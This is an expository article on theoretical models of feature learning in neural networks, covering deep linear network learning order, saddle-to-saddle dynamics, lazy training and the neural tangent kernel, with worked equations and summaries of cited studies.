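# What solvable models of feature learning predict about the representations neural networks learn

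## What is a learned representation, and what does it mean to solve a model of one?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels or text with the word that comes next. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called its internal representations, which often have a structure that nobody programmed in. In the vectors that networks learn for words, for example, the difference between "king" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman". This was one of the findings that motivated *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studies how networks store properties of their inputs.

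In principle, researchers can calculate where this structure comes from. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the equations of training and record every number in the network at every step. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics". But the equations are nonlinear, coupled and have billions of variables, so theorists have turned to simplified networks that they can solve with pen and paper. These models predict which structure a network learns first, how far its representations move during training, how many properties fit into one layer and what shape a concept takes. It is much less settled how many of these predictions hold in networks of realistic size.

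### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first layer multiplies the input vector x by a 2 × 2 matrix W₁ and applies a function φ to each of the two results, which gives the hidden vector h. The second layer multiplies h by another 2 × 2 matrix, W₂, to give the output ŷ:

h = φ(W₁x),  ŷ = W₂h

The eight entries of the two matrices are the weights, and the number of hidden units, here two, is the width. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If φ returns its input unchanged, the network is linear. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains a two-layer block of the same form, but with added constants and thousands of hidden units (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

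The loss measures how badly the outputs fit the examples, such as by the average squared difference between ŷ and the correct answer y. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate. As the steps become infinitely small, the updates approach the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), known as gradient flow.

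For a single weight w with the loss ½(s − w)², gradient flow is dw/dt = s − w, and its solution starting from zero is w(t) = s(1 − e⁻ᵗ). At time 1 the weight has covered 63.2% of the distance to its target s. Gradient descent covers 65.1% in ten steps of size 0.1, and 63.4% in a hundred steps of size 0.01. Gradient flow therefore approximates gradient descent well when the steps are small and poorly when they are large. With a learning rate above 2, gradient descent overshoots the target by more at every update and never settles, while the gradient flow solution still converges to s.

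### Geometry without axes

A representation assigns a vector to every input. In the small network, the representation is h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) characterizes a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs. Three linear versions of the network, applied to the same three inputs, show what information the kernel keeps and what it loses. The first copies the input into the hidden layer, the second rotates it by about 53 degrees, and the third doubles the first unit.

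| Input | Hidden vector, copied | Hidden vector, rotated | Hidden vector, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) |
| B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| C = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (2, 1) |

In the copying network the inner products are A·A = 1, B·B = 1, C·C = 2, A·B = 0, A·C = 1 and B·C = 1. The rotated network has the same six inner products; for example, A·C = 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. These numbers, which are the entries of the kernel, determine every length, angle and distance among the three points, but not how the points are oriented relative to the axes, so they don't determine how a single unit responds. In the copying network the first unit responds to A and C but not to B, while after the rotation its response is positive for A, strongly negative for B and slightly negative for C.

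The stretched network has a different kernel, with A·A = 4 and C·C = 5. All three networks can still produce identical outputs, because W₂ can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation, so a network's outputs don't determine its kernel. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a stretch should count as a real difference and a rotation should not, because of how each affects training. Rotating the activations leaves gradient descent statistically unchanged if the random initial weights favour no direction, whereas stretching them changes which directions the network learns quickly. They also observe that the directions in which activations are largest are similar across networks trained from different random starts.

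The argument applies most directly to linear networks. A ReLU acts on each unit separately and cannot output a negative number, so a ReLU layer could never produce the rotated vectors in the table. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes the axes special and may encourage the network to align properties with single neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) provides some evidence that the axes matter in practice. It compared networks neuron by neuron and found that the responses of individual units recur across networks more often than expected by chance, even in deep layers. A theory of the kernel leaves out the axes, so it cannot predict whether a concept has its own neuron. It can still predict the angle between two concepts if each concept's direction is a difference between representations.

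### Splitting a task into modes

Suppose the linear form of the small network has to output (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. It must then output (3, 3) for C, and the map it has to learn is the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength, the singular value, and sends the result along one direction of the output. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. For M, the input (1, 1) comes out as (3, 3), three times as long, and the input (1, −1) comes out unchanged. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and

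M = 3 · ½ [1 1; 1 1] + 1 · ½ [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. (In this example each input direction equals its output direction, which is not so in general.) If the inputs in the training data are uncorrelated and equally variable, M is, up to a constant, also the table of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. Theorists call each piece a mode. The strong mode here carries what A and B have in common and the weak one carries what sets them apart. A network that had learned only the strong mode would answer C perfectly and would give (1.5, 1.5) for both A and B, unable to tell them apart.

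### Two meanings of "feature"

Theorists of training use "feature" for whatever the hidden units compute. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, define the k-th feature as the k-th entry of the last hidden vector, whether or not it means anything to a person. Simon and colleagues report that theorists disagree on the full definition of feature learning but agree that it requires at least that the hidden activations for a given input change from their values at initialization. Training that changes them is called "rich", and training that leaves them almost fixed is called "lazy". The term "rich" is vague. *Get rich quick* (2024) notes that researchers often define it merely as not lazy, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) adds that it covers quite different kinds of learning.

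Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use "feature" to mean something meaningful, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a sentence. They have had trouble defining it precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and worked with the last, which they concede is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and affects the network's behaviour when someone intervenes on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that researchers use the word sometimes for the property of the input and sometimes for the thing inside the network that carries it. It is clearest to use "feature"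 for the property, "direction" for the vector that carries it in many models, and "feature learning" for the change in hidden representations during training.

Results about features in one sense do not automatically apply to features in the other. Interpretable-looking directions can exist where no feature learning has taken place. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions whose weights were random. On both they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden vector up into many rarely active directions. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of a sample of directions, and they scored each explanation on how well it picked out the words that activated the direction. In many settings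 the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes. Training did change the directions, though the standard score hardly reflected this. In random networks they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), and they did not become more complex in later layers as they did after training.

Representations can also change a great deal without becoming useful. Nam and colleagues measured richness by checking whether the last hidden layer had shrunk to just the directions that the outputs need, on a scale where 0 is richest. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, scored 0.031 with the true labels and 0.034 with randomly shuffled labels, so its representations reorganized about as thoroughly in both cases. Its accuracy on new pictures was 95.0% with the true labels and 9.5%, no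 better than guessing, with the shuffled ones. Meanwhile, a network for handwritten digits reached 96.8% when only its last layer was trained and its hidden representations stayed random, against 99.1% with full training. These results concern accuracy, which is not the same as interpretability. Simon and colleagues list the link between the two senses of "feature" among the field's open problems.

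### What a solution is, and what it costs

The formula s(1 − e⁻ᵗ) is a closed-form solution that gives the state of training at any time. Most solvable models provide only a few equations for a few summary quantities. A computer can solve these equations and compare the results with a simulation of the actual network. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses this approach, which goes back to work by Saad and Solla in the 1990s. It derives differential equations for averages over many weights, called order parameters, instead of tracking every weight. The equations work only if these averages lose their randomness as the network grows. The paper assumes that they do, as earlier authors had proved for two-layer networks with few hidden neurons.

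Solvable models depend on assumptions like this. Depending on the model, the theorist gives up nonlinearity, finite width, realistic data, or the freedom to start from arbitrary weights. Giving up realistic data may be the most serious limitation. Kornblith and colleagues called the theoretical studies of training dynamics available in 2019 "fundamentally limited" because they ignored how training interacts with structured data.

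Most of the predictions come from four families of models. Deep linear networks drop φ and multiply several weight matrices together. Their output is linear in the input, but their training is not linear, because the weights multiply one another. Models of infinitely wide networks replace individual hidden units with the statistics of the whole population, and the scale of the output determines whether the representations change during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that dividing the output by the square root of the width keeps the representations fixed, while dividing it by the width lets them change. Toy models of superposition represent many rarely active features in a layer with fewer dimensions, which shows how the features' directions share the space. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, five features in two dimensions form a pentagon. The last family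 keeps φ and simplifies the data instead, for example by using random inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions. Simon and colleagues judge that each of these nonlinear models captures part of what real networks do, and that no common framework connects them.

People can mean three things, of very different strength, when they say such a model "works". The weakest is that the theory matches the toy setting it was derived for. For example, the formulas for deep linear networks reproduce the learning curves of simulated deep linear networks. This confirms the algebra and the approximations, but doesn't show that the theory applies to any other network.

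Matching the trend in a large network is a stronger result, but it is often ambiguous evidence because several theories can predict the same trend. For example, the loss of large networks falls as a power law as their size, data or compute grows, and theorists have derived power laws from the dimension of the data, from superposition and from the structure of tasks. Simon and colleagues conclude that none of these accounts can yet reliably predict the exponent in realistic settings, although recent work has begun to make progress toward this.

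The hardest test is to predict a number correctly for a large network. The best-known success concerns the learning rate. Theory gives a rule for rescaling it as width grows, so engineers can find the best value on a narrow transformer and use it on a wide one, where it stays close to the best. Even this prediction starts from a measurement on a small network, and it concerns a training setting rather than the content of a representation. The theory also strictly applies only to very large widths, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

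## In what order do networks learn the structure in their data?

A linear network that starts from small weights learns the strong modes of its task before the weak ones, and a formula gives the delay between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this formula for networks with one or more hidden layers. Most work on learning order still uses it as a reference point, including work on highly nonlinear networks.

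### From two weight matrices to one equation per mode

The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. With a squared-error loss, gradient flow changes the two matrices according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁Q)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁Q)W₁ᵀ

Here Σ is the table of correlations between correct outputs and inputs, and Q is the table of correlations among the inputs. The symbol ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. The term in brackets is the part of the correlations that the network does not yet reproduce. The data enter the equations only through Σ and Q, so two datasets that share these tables produce identical training runs from the same initial weights.

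These equations are hard to solve in general because each matrix multiplies the other's gradient. Saxe and colleagues simplified them by assuming whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that Q is the identity matrix and drops out. They then split Σ into its modes, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s.

They also assumed that the initial weights line up with these modes. The first layer sends each v to its own hidden direction with some strength c, the second layer sends that hidden direction on to u with strength d, and the hidden directions of different modes are perpendicular. Inserting such weights into the equations produces no term that mixes one mode with another. The directions stay fixed, and for each mode only two numbers change:

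τ dc/dt = d(s − cd),  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The product a = cd is the mode's current strength in the network. The product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a).

One more fact closes the equation. Both c² and d² grow at the rate 2cd(s − cd)/τ, so their difference c² − d² never changes. It is a conserved quantity, like energy in mechanics, and it has a similar origin: doubling c and halving d leaves the network's output as it was, and a symmetry of this kind implies a conservation law. For whole matrices the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, and it stays constant whatever the data and whether or not the weights are aligned, though only under gradient flow. If both layers start small, the difference starts near zero and stays there, so the two layers grow in step. Setting c = d gives c² + d² = 2a, and therefore

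τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a(0))

The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a(0) − 1). For example, if two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at a(0) = 0.001, and τ = 1, the strong mode reaches half strength at t = 1.04 and the weak one at t = 3.45. The strong mode is 90% complete by t = 1.31, but the weak one doesn't reach 10% until t = 2.35, and the loss hardly changes between those two times.

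The factor a on the right-hand side causes the delay. Each layer's update is proportional to the other layer's weight, so a mode that is still weak in the network receives only a small gradient. Early growth is therefore exponential at the rate 2s, and small differences in s become large differences in a. A network with a single weight matrix lacks this factor, so each of its modes follows s(1 − e⁻ᵗ), the curve of the single weight in the previous section, and all of them reach half their final strength at t = 0.69.

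In practice, networks don't start with weights that line up with the modes, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the formula still closely approximates linear networks that start from small random weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. While the weights are small, those of every hidden unit grow along each mode's directions at a rate set by s, so the strongest mode soon dominates and the weights align with it. Noise from training on small random batches doesn't change the order. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a six-layer linear network learned five modes from strongest to weakest both with and without this noise, though more slowly with it.

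### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the formula to the psychological question of why children usually learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish. In their example, the network has to output the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version with seven properties, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property to itself (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark, the rose has petals).

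The modes of this dataset follow its family tree. The strongest represents what all four items share, the next separates animals from plants, and two equally weak ones separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Because c = d = √a, the hidden representation of item i has the coordinate √a(t) · vᵢ along each mode, where vᵢ is the item's entry in v. The representation kernel for items i and j is therefore the sum of a(t)vᵢvⱼ over the modes. The table shows three of its entries after each stage, idealized so that every mode finishes before the next begins. The times again assume a(0) = 0.001 and τ = 1.

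| Latest mode learned | Strength s | Half strength at t | Canary · canary | Canary · salmon | Canary · oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.45 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

At first all four items share one representation. They then separate into animals and plants, and each group later splits again. Saxe and colleagues derived this pattern analytically, after it had appeared in earlier simulations of a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants. They compared the two results only qualitatively, using two-dimensional pictures of the representations.

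The model also predicts temporary errors. Once the network has learned the first two modes, it treats the salmon as a typical animal, with some ability to fly. With the values above, its output for "salmon flies" peaks at about 0.38 near t = 2.6, then falls back to zero once it learns the third mode. The peak moves closer to 0.5 when the initial weights are smaller. A network with one weight matrix never makes this error, because it learns all its modes in proportion and their contributions cancel throughout training. Children make comparable errors, such as believing that worms have bones.

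The models predict that networks learn strong modes first. Broad distinctions therefore come first only when their modes are the strongest, as they are in data generated by an evolutionary tree. Saxe and colleagues also constructed similarity patterns in which intermediate categories, such as birds, differ so sharply from one another that their modes are the strongest, and the network learns those first.

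Some structure is too weak to learn. In theory, a linear network can learn a category hidden in random noise only if the category exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many items and properties belong to it and how much more often its members have those properties than other items do. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is just above the threshold. The network would not learn a somewhat smaller one.

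### How depth and small weights keep the rank low

The rank of a linear map is the number of modes it contains. A network that learns its modes one at a time passes through maps of rank one, two, three and so on. During each plateau in the loss, the network stays near a map of lower rank than the task requires. These plateaus lie near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The bias towards low rank matters whenever training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow. According to Saxe and colleagues, a linear network with only k hidden units ends up with only the k strongest modes.

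Smaller initial weights strengthen the bias, and so does depth. With L weight matrices that start at equal strength, the equation for a mode becomes

τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a)

This reduces to the two earlier equations for L = 1 and L = 2. For larger L the exponent rises towards 2, so the gradient for weak modes is even smaller. The table gives solutions for the modes with s = 4 and s = 1, again with τ = 1.

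| Weight matrices | a(0) | Strong mode at half strength | Weak mode at half strength | Weak mode's progress when the strong one is at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.37 | 9.14 | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for random initial weights. If the weights start at size ε, by the time they reach order 1 along the strongest mode, their size along all other modes is only of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For strengths 4 and 1, the exponent is 3/4. If s₁ and s₂ are equal, the exponent is zero and the network learns both modes together.

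Part of the depth effect survives in nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that when a deep ReLU network leaves the region of very small weights along the fastest route, the largest singular value of the ℓ-th weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This guarantee is weak, since the factor only reaches 2 at the sixteenth layer, and it covers only the first escape.

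A related effect appears without small weights. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how a single gradient step changes the kernel of every layer in a very wide linear network. Each kernel gains a rank-one component aligned with the targets. This component is larger in later layers, in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 for the first three, so the representations in later layers change most.

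### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues ran the most direct test of the theory alongside the original derivation. They trained a network with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones, on 32 items whose 1,000 properties followed a five-level tree. They then measured how strongly the network carried each mode over time and compared the results with the theoretical curves. The match was reasonable, and it was not guaranteed. They cautioned that the agreement probably depends on the task, and that the formula should lose accuracy once the units leave their linear range.

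In a more recent experiment, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*) varied the strength of a property. They trained a convolutional image classifier on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. Under stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it began to use the pixel. On test images where the digit and pixel indicated different labels, the network's reliance on each followed curves of the same shape as those for a strong and a weak mode. Only the shape of the curves counts as evidence, because the experiment had no independent measurement of the two strengths. Making the pixel brighter hurt the network's performance on digits without a pixel, as expected if networks learn stronger properties earlier.

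Most other studies show the trend without testing the formula. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that deep networks first learn essentially a linear classifier and become more complex later, but it leaves open why. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) conjectures that classifiers first exploit simple statistics of their inputs, such as averages, and only later use statistics that involve several input values at once. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) repeats that paper's example of a single artificial neuron that separates two rectangles of points. The neuron's dividing line rotates during training, and statistics beyond means and covariances improve it only late in training.

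Deep linear theory fits the beginning of this sequence. When the outputs are class labels, each row of Σ is the sum of the inputs in one class, so Σ contains only class averages. But a network whose representations never change can also learn simple functions first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) points out that the fixed kernels of common architectures are strongly biased towards simplicity. The trend alone therefore doesn't favour Saxe and colleagues' explanation.

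### The order of skills in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order in what language models learn during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They tested ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 tasks at about 20 points in each training run. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 were composite, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals.

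A model was counted as having learned a task when its accuracy on that task first passed 80%. The order in which models learned the tasks was similar across the 45 pairs of models, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and a mean of 0.81, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means unrelated orders. All the models learned copying early, followed by changes of case, then grammatical forms such as plurals, then translation, with multistep problems towards the end. Models learned a composite task no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3.

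This is good evidence that models trained on different text share a learning order, but it hardly tests the theory of modes, because Liu and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with an order calculated from the training data. A direct test would need an estimate of each skill's strength s in the text and, ideally, a second model trained on text with that strength deliberately changed. The finding about composite tasks also does not follow from the theory, because the modes of a linear network grow independently, so none is a prerequisite for another.

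The correlation also depends on the choice of threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model first reached half of its own best accuracy on a task, the mean correlation fell to 0.53, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero. They suspect that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor final score without having learned anything useful. They may well be right, but the theory also measures progress by when a quantity reaches half of its final value, and the evidence for a shared order is much less convincing by that measure.

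The order in which language models learn the simplest statistics of text is more closely linked to correlations, since the models learn the frequencies of short word sequences before those of longer ones.

### Where the prediction fails

**Correlated inputs.** Real inputs are rarely white. If the inputs vary along a mode's direction v with variance q, and the correct output is m times the input along that direction, then the correlation is s = qm and the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2qa(m − a). If one mode has m = 4 and q = 1 and another has m = 1 and q = 9, the second now reaches half strength at t = 0.38 and the first at t = 1.04, although the map the network has to learn is unchanged. Large but irrelevant variation in the inputs can't create a mode, but it can make the network learn a weak mode sooner if they share a direction.

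This is still the easy case, because the main directions of variation in the inputs coincide with the modes. When they don't, the modes interact and the separate equations no longer hold. Saxe and colleagues found that the two sets of directions approximately coincide for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, but there is no general reason to expect this in other datasets.

Whitening, which makes inputs vary equally in all directions, can also remove what makes learned representations useful. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, the representations after one gradient step predicted new data from such inputs no better than well-tuned regression on the initial representations. The learned representations did improve predictions when the inputs varied strongly along a direction that mattered for the task.

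Suppose the first layer starts with a large weight, c = 2, for each mode, and the second layer starts at d = 0. The conserved difference c² − d² is then 4, so c² + d² is at least 4 from the start, and learning isn't delayed until a mode has grown. The modes with s = 4 and s = 1 reach half strength at almost the same time, t = 0.15 and t = 0.17. While the network learns the weak mode completely, the first layer's weight for it moves only from 2 to 2.06.

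Whether a network learns in steps depends on the rank of its initial weights as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus gradually shorten as random initial weights get larger, but that a network still learns in steps if it starts from large, slightly perturbed low-rank weights. Such a network starts close to one with fewer hidden units, and the remaining modes still have to grow from almost nothing.

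**Other optimizers.** The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the default for deep networks has long been Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Muon, a newer optimizer used for DeepSeek-V4 among other models, also differs from gradient descent, but theorists can solve its dynamics. It sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to roughly 1, so strong and weak modes receive updates of the same size. In an aligned linear network, c and d then grow at constant speed, a grows as t², and a mode finishes at a time proportional to √s. Weaker modes therefore finish first. The mode with s = 1 finishes at time 1, and the one with s = 4 at time 2.

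Dragutinović and colleagues showed that learning everything at once can also change what a network learns. They trained linear networks to translate between seven input codes and seven output channels through a shared hidden layer, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With stochastic gradient descent, the network found a common representation of rank four and handled the unseen pairings correctly. With a simplified form of Muon, which learns everything at once, it fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but failed on the rest. In their experiment with digits and pixels, however, Muon did better than gradient descent when the misleading pixel was bright enough to be the stronger property.

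The linear-network theory does not predict when a network will learn structure that is absent from the correlations between inputs and outputs. Suppose two independent inputs each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the correct output is their product. Neither input on its own is correlated with the output, so Σ is zero and a linear network of any depth cannot learn the task. But two ReLU units and a constant can compute the product exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

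A nonlinear network may never learn the complex structure in a dataset that also contains a simpler cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used datasets in which a simple property and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple property reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. This is probably because, once a network has learned the simple property, too little error remains to drive further learning.

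Nonlinear networks can also learn in steps for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues analysed networks whose units respond to the square of their input. The unit with the largest initial weights grows first and the others follow one by one, so the loss curve has plateaus even when all the modes are equally strong. Adding units shortens these plateaus because the initial weights are then closer in size, whereas extra width makes hardly any difference in a linear network. Either mechanism can produce a loss curve with steps, and training the same model at several widths is one way to distinguish them.

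## When do a network's representations stay almost fixed during training?

A network can learn a task completely while its hidden representations hardly change, as the linear network with a large initial first-layer weight did. This is called lazy training, and it happens when a tiny change in the weights is enough to correct the output. Researchers can then predict the whole course of training from a table of numbers computed at the start. But the lazy theory is mostly a poor description of ordinary networks trained from scratch.

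### From the weights to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output, taken here to be a single number. Close to the initial weights θ₀, it is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output, not the loss, with respect to all the weights. This expression is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. A deep linear network makes the opposite simplification.

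With the loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², gradient flow changes the weights at the rate dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output for any input x changes:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much training on x′ changes the output for x. If only the last layer is trained, ∇f(x) is the last hidden vector, so the NTK equals the representation kernel. Training the earlier layers adds further terms to the NTK.

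The equation for df/dt holds for any network under gradient flow. It is usually hard to solve because ∇f, and therefore K, changes along with the weights. But if the linear approximation stays accurate throughout training, K keeps its initial value and the solution is kernel regression, an older method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

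Here K is the table of kernel values among the training inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and y and f₀ list the correct answers and initial outputs for the training inputs. Suppose there are two training inputs, A and B, with correct answers 1 and 0, initial outputs of zero, and a kernel table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then K⁻¹y = (2/3, −1/3). If a new input has kernel value 1 with A and 0 with B, and its initial output is also zero, the trained network outputs 2/3, which can be calculated without the trained weights.

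### Why very wide networks become lazy

Take a two-layer network with n hidden units and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ · x)

where the initial weights are random and of order 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output from growing with the width. It also means that each weight has a gradient of order 1/√n. To change the output by an amount of order 1, each weight only has to move by about 1/√n, because n contributions of size 1/n add up. The hidden activations move just as little, by roughly 1% at a width of 10,000 and 0.1% at a width of a million. The kernel is an average over the hidden units, so it hardly changes either.

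Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width of a fully connected network of any depth goes to infinity, the kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the function φ and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays at that limit during training. In their simulations of four-layer networks, the kernel grew visibly during 200 steps of training at a width of 500 but barely changed at a width of 10,000.

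### Output scale alone is enough

Width is not essential to this effect. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model becomes lazy if its initial output is near zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough number α. A network with two weights is enough to see why:

f = α(ab − 1)

Suppose a linear network with one hidden unit and input 1 has output α(ab − 1), where a is the hidden activation, b is the output weight and α is a scale factor. Subtracting 1 makes the initial output zero when a = b = 1. If the correct output is 1, training ends when ab = 1 + 1/α. Training conserves a² − b², so a and b stay equal and both end at √(1 + 1/α). The neural tangent kernel, α²(a² + b²), therefore grows from 2α² to 2α²(1 + 1/α), a relative change of 1/α.

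| α | Hidden activation after training (1 at the start) | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.317 | 1,000% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1% |

All four networks end with the same output. With a large α, the output is so sensitive to the weights that the network reaches its target before the hidden activation has moved far.

Chizat and colleagues give a general test for squared error. Training is lazy if the initial error, multiplied by the curvature of the output as a function of the weights and divided by the square of the output's slope, is much less than 1. In the example, this quantity is 1/(2α), which is 0.005 at α = 100 and 0.5 at α = 1. For a two-layer network with random weights, it goes to zero as the width n grows if the output factor shrinks more slowly than 1/n, as the usual factor 1/√n does. A factor of 1/n doesn't meet this condition.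 *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that non-lazy infinite-width limits can perform better.

Simon and colleagues repeated one of the original demonstrations by training a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units' weights grew and gathered around the weight directions of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

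### What the lazy theory predicts

The most direct prediction is that training does not change a lazy network's representation kernel. Any geometry that researchers find in its hidden layers must therefore have been there when its weights were random.

The theory also predicts the order in which a network learns. The error on the training set splits into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel table, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the corresponding components should halve in about 15, 642 and 889 units of training time. The first component is nearly the same for every digit, so the network should learn the average output long before anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

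In a lazy network, the inputs and the architecture determine how fast each component of the error shrinks, before the network has seen any labels. In a deep linear network, by contrast, a mode's speed depends on its correlation with the correct outputs. The components in a lazy network also start shrinking together, without the long delays that small initial weights cause. Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted decay along the second component with networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Wider networks followed the prediction more closely, while narrower ones seemed to learn faster, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

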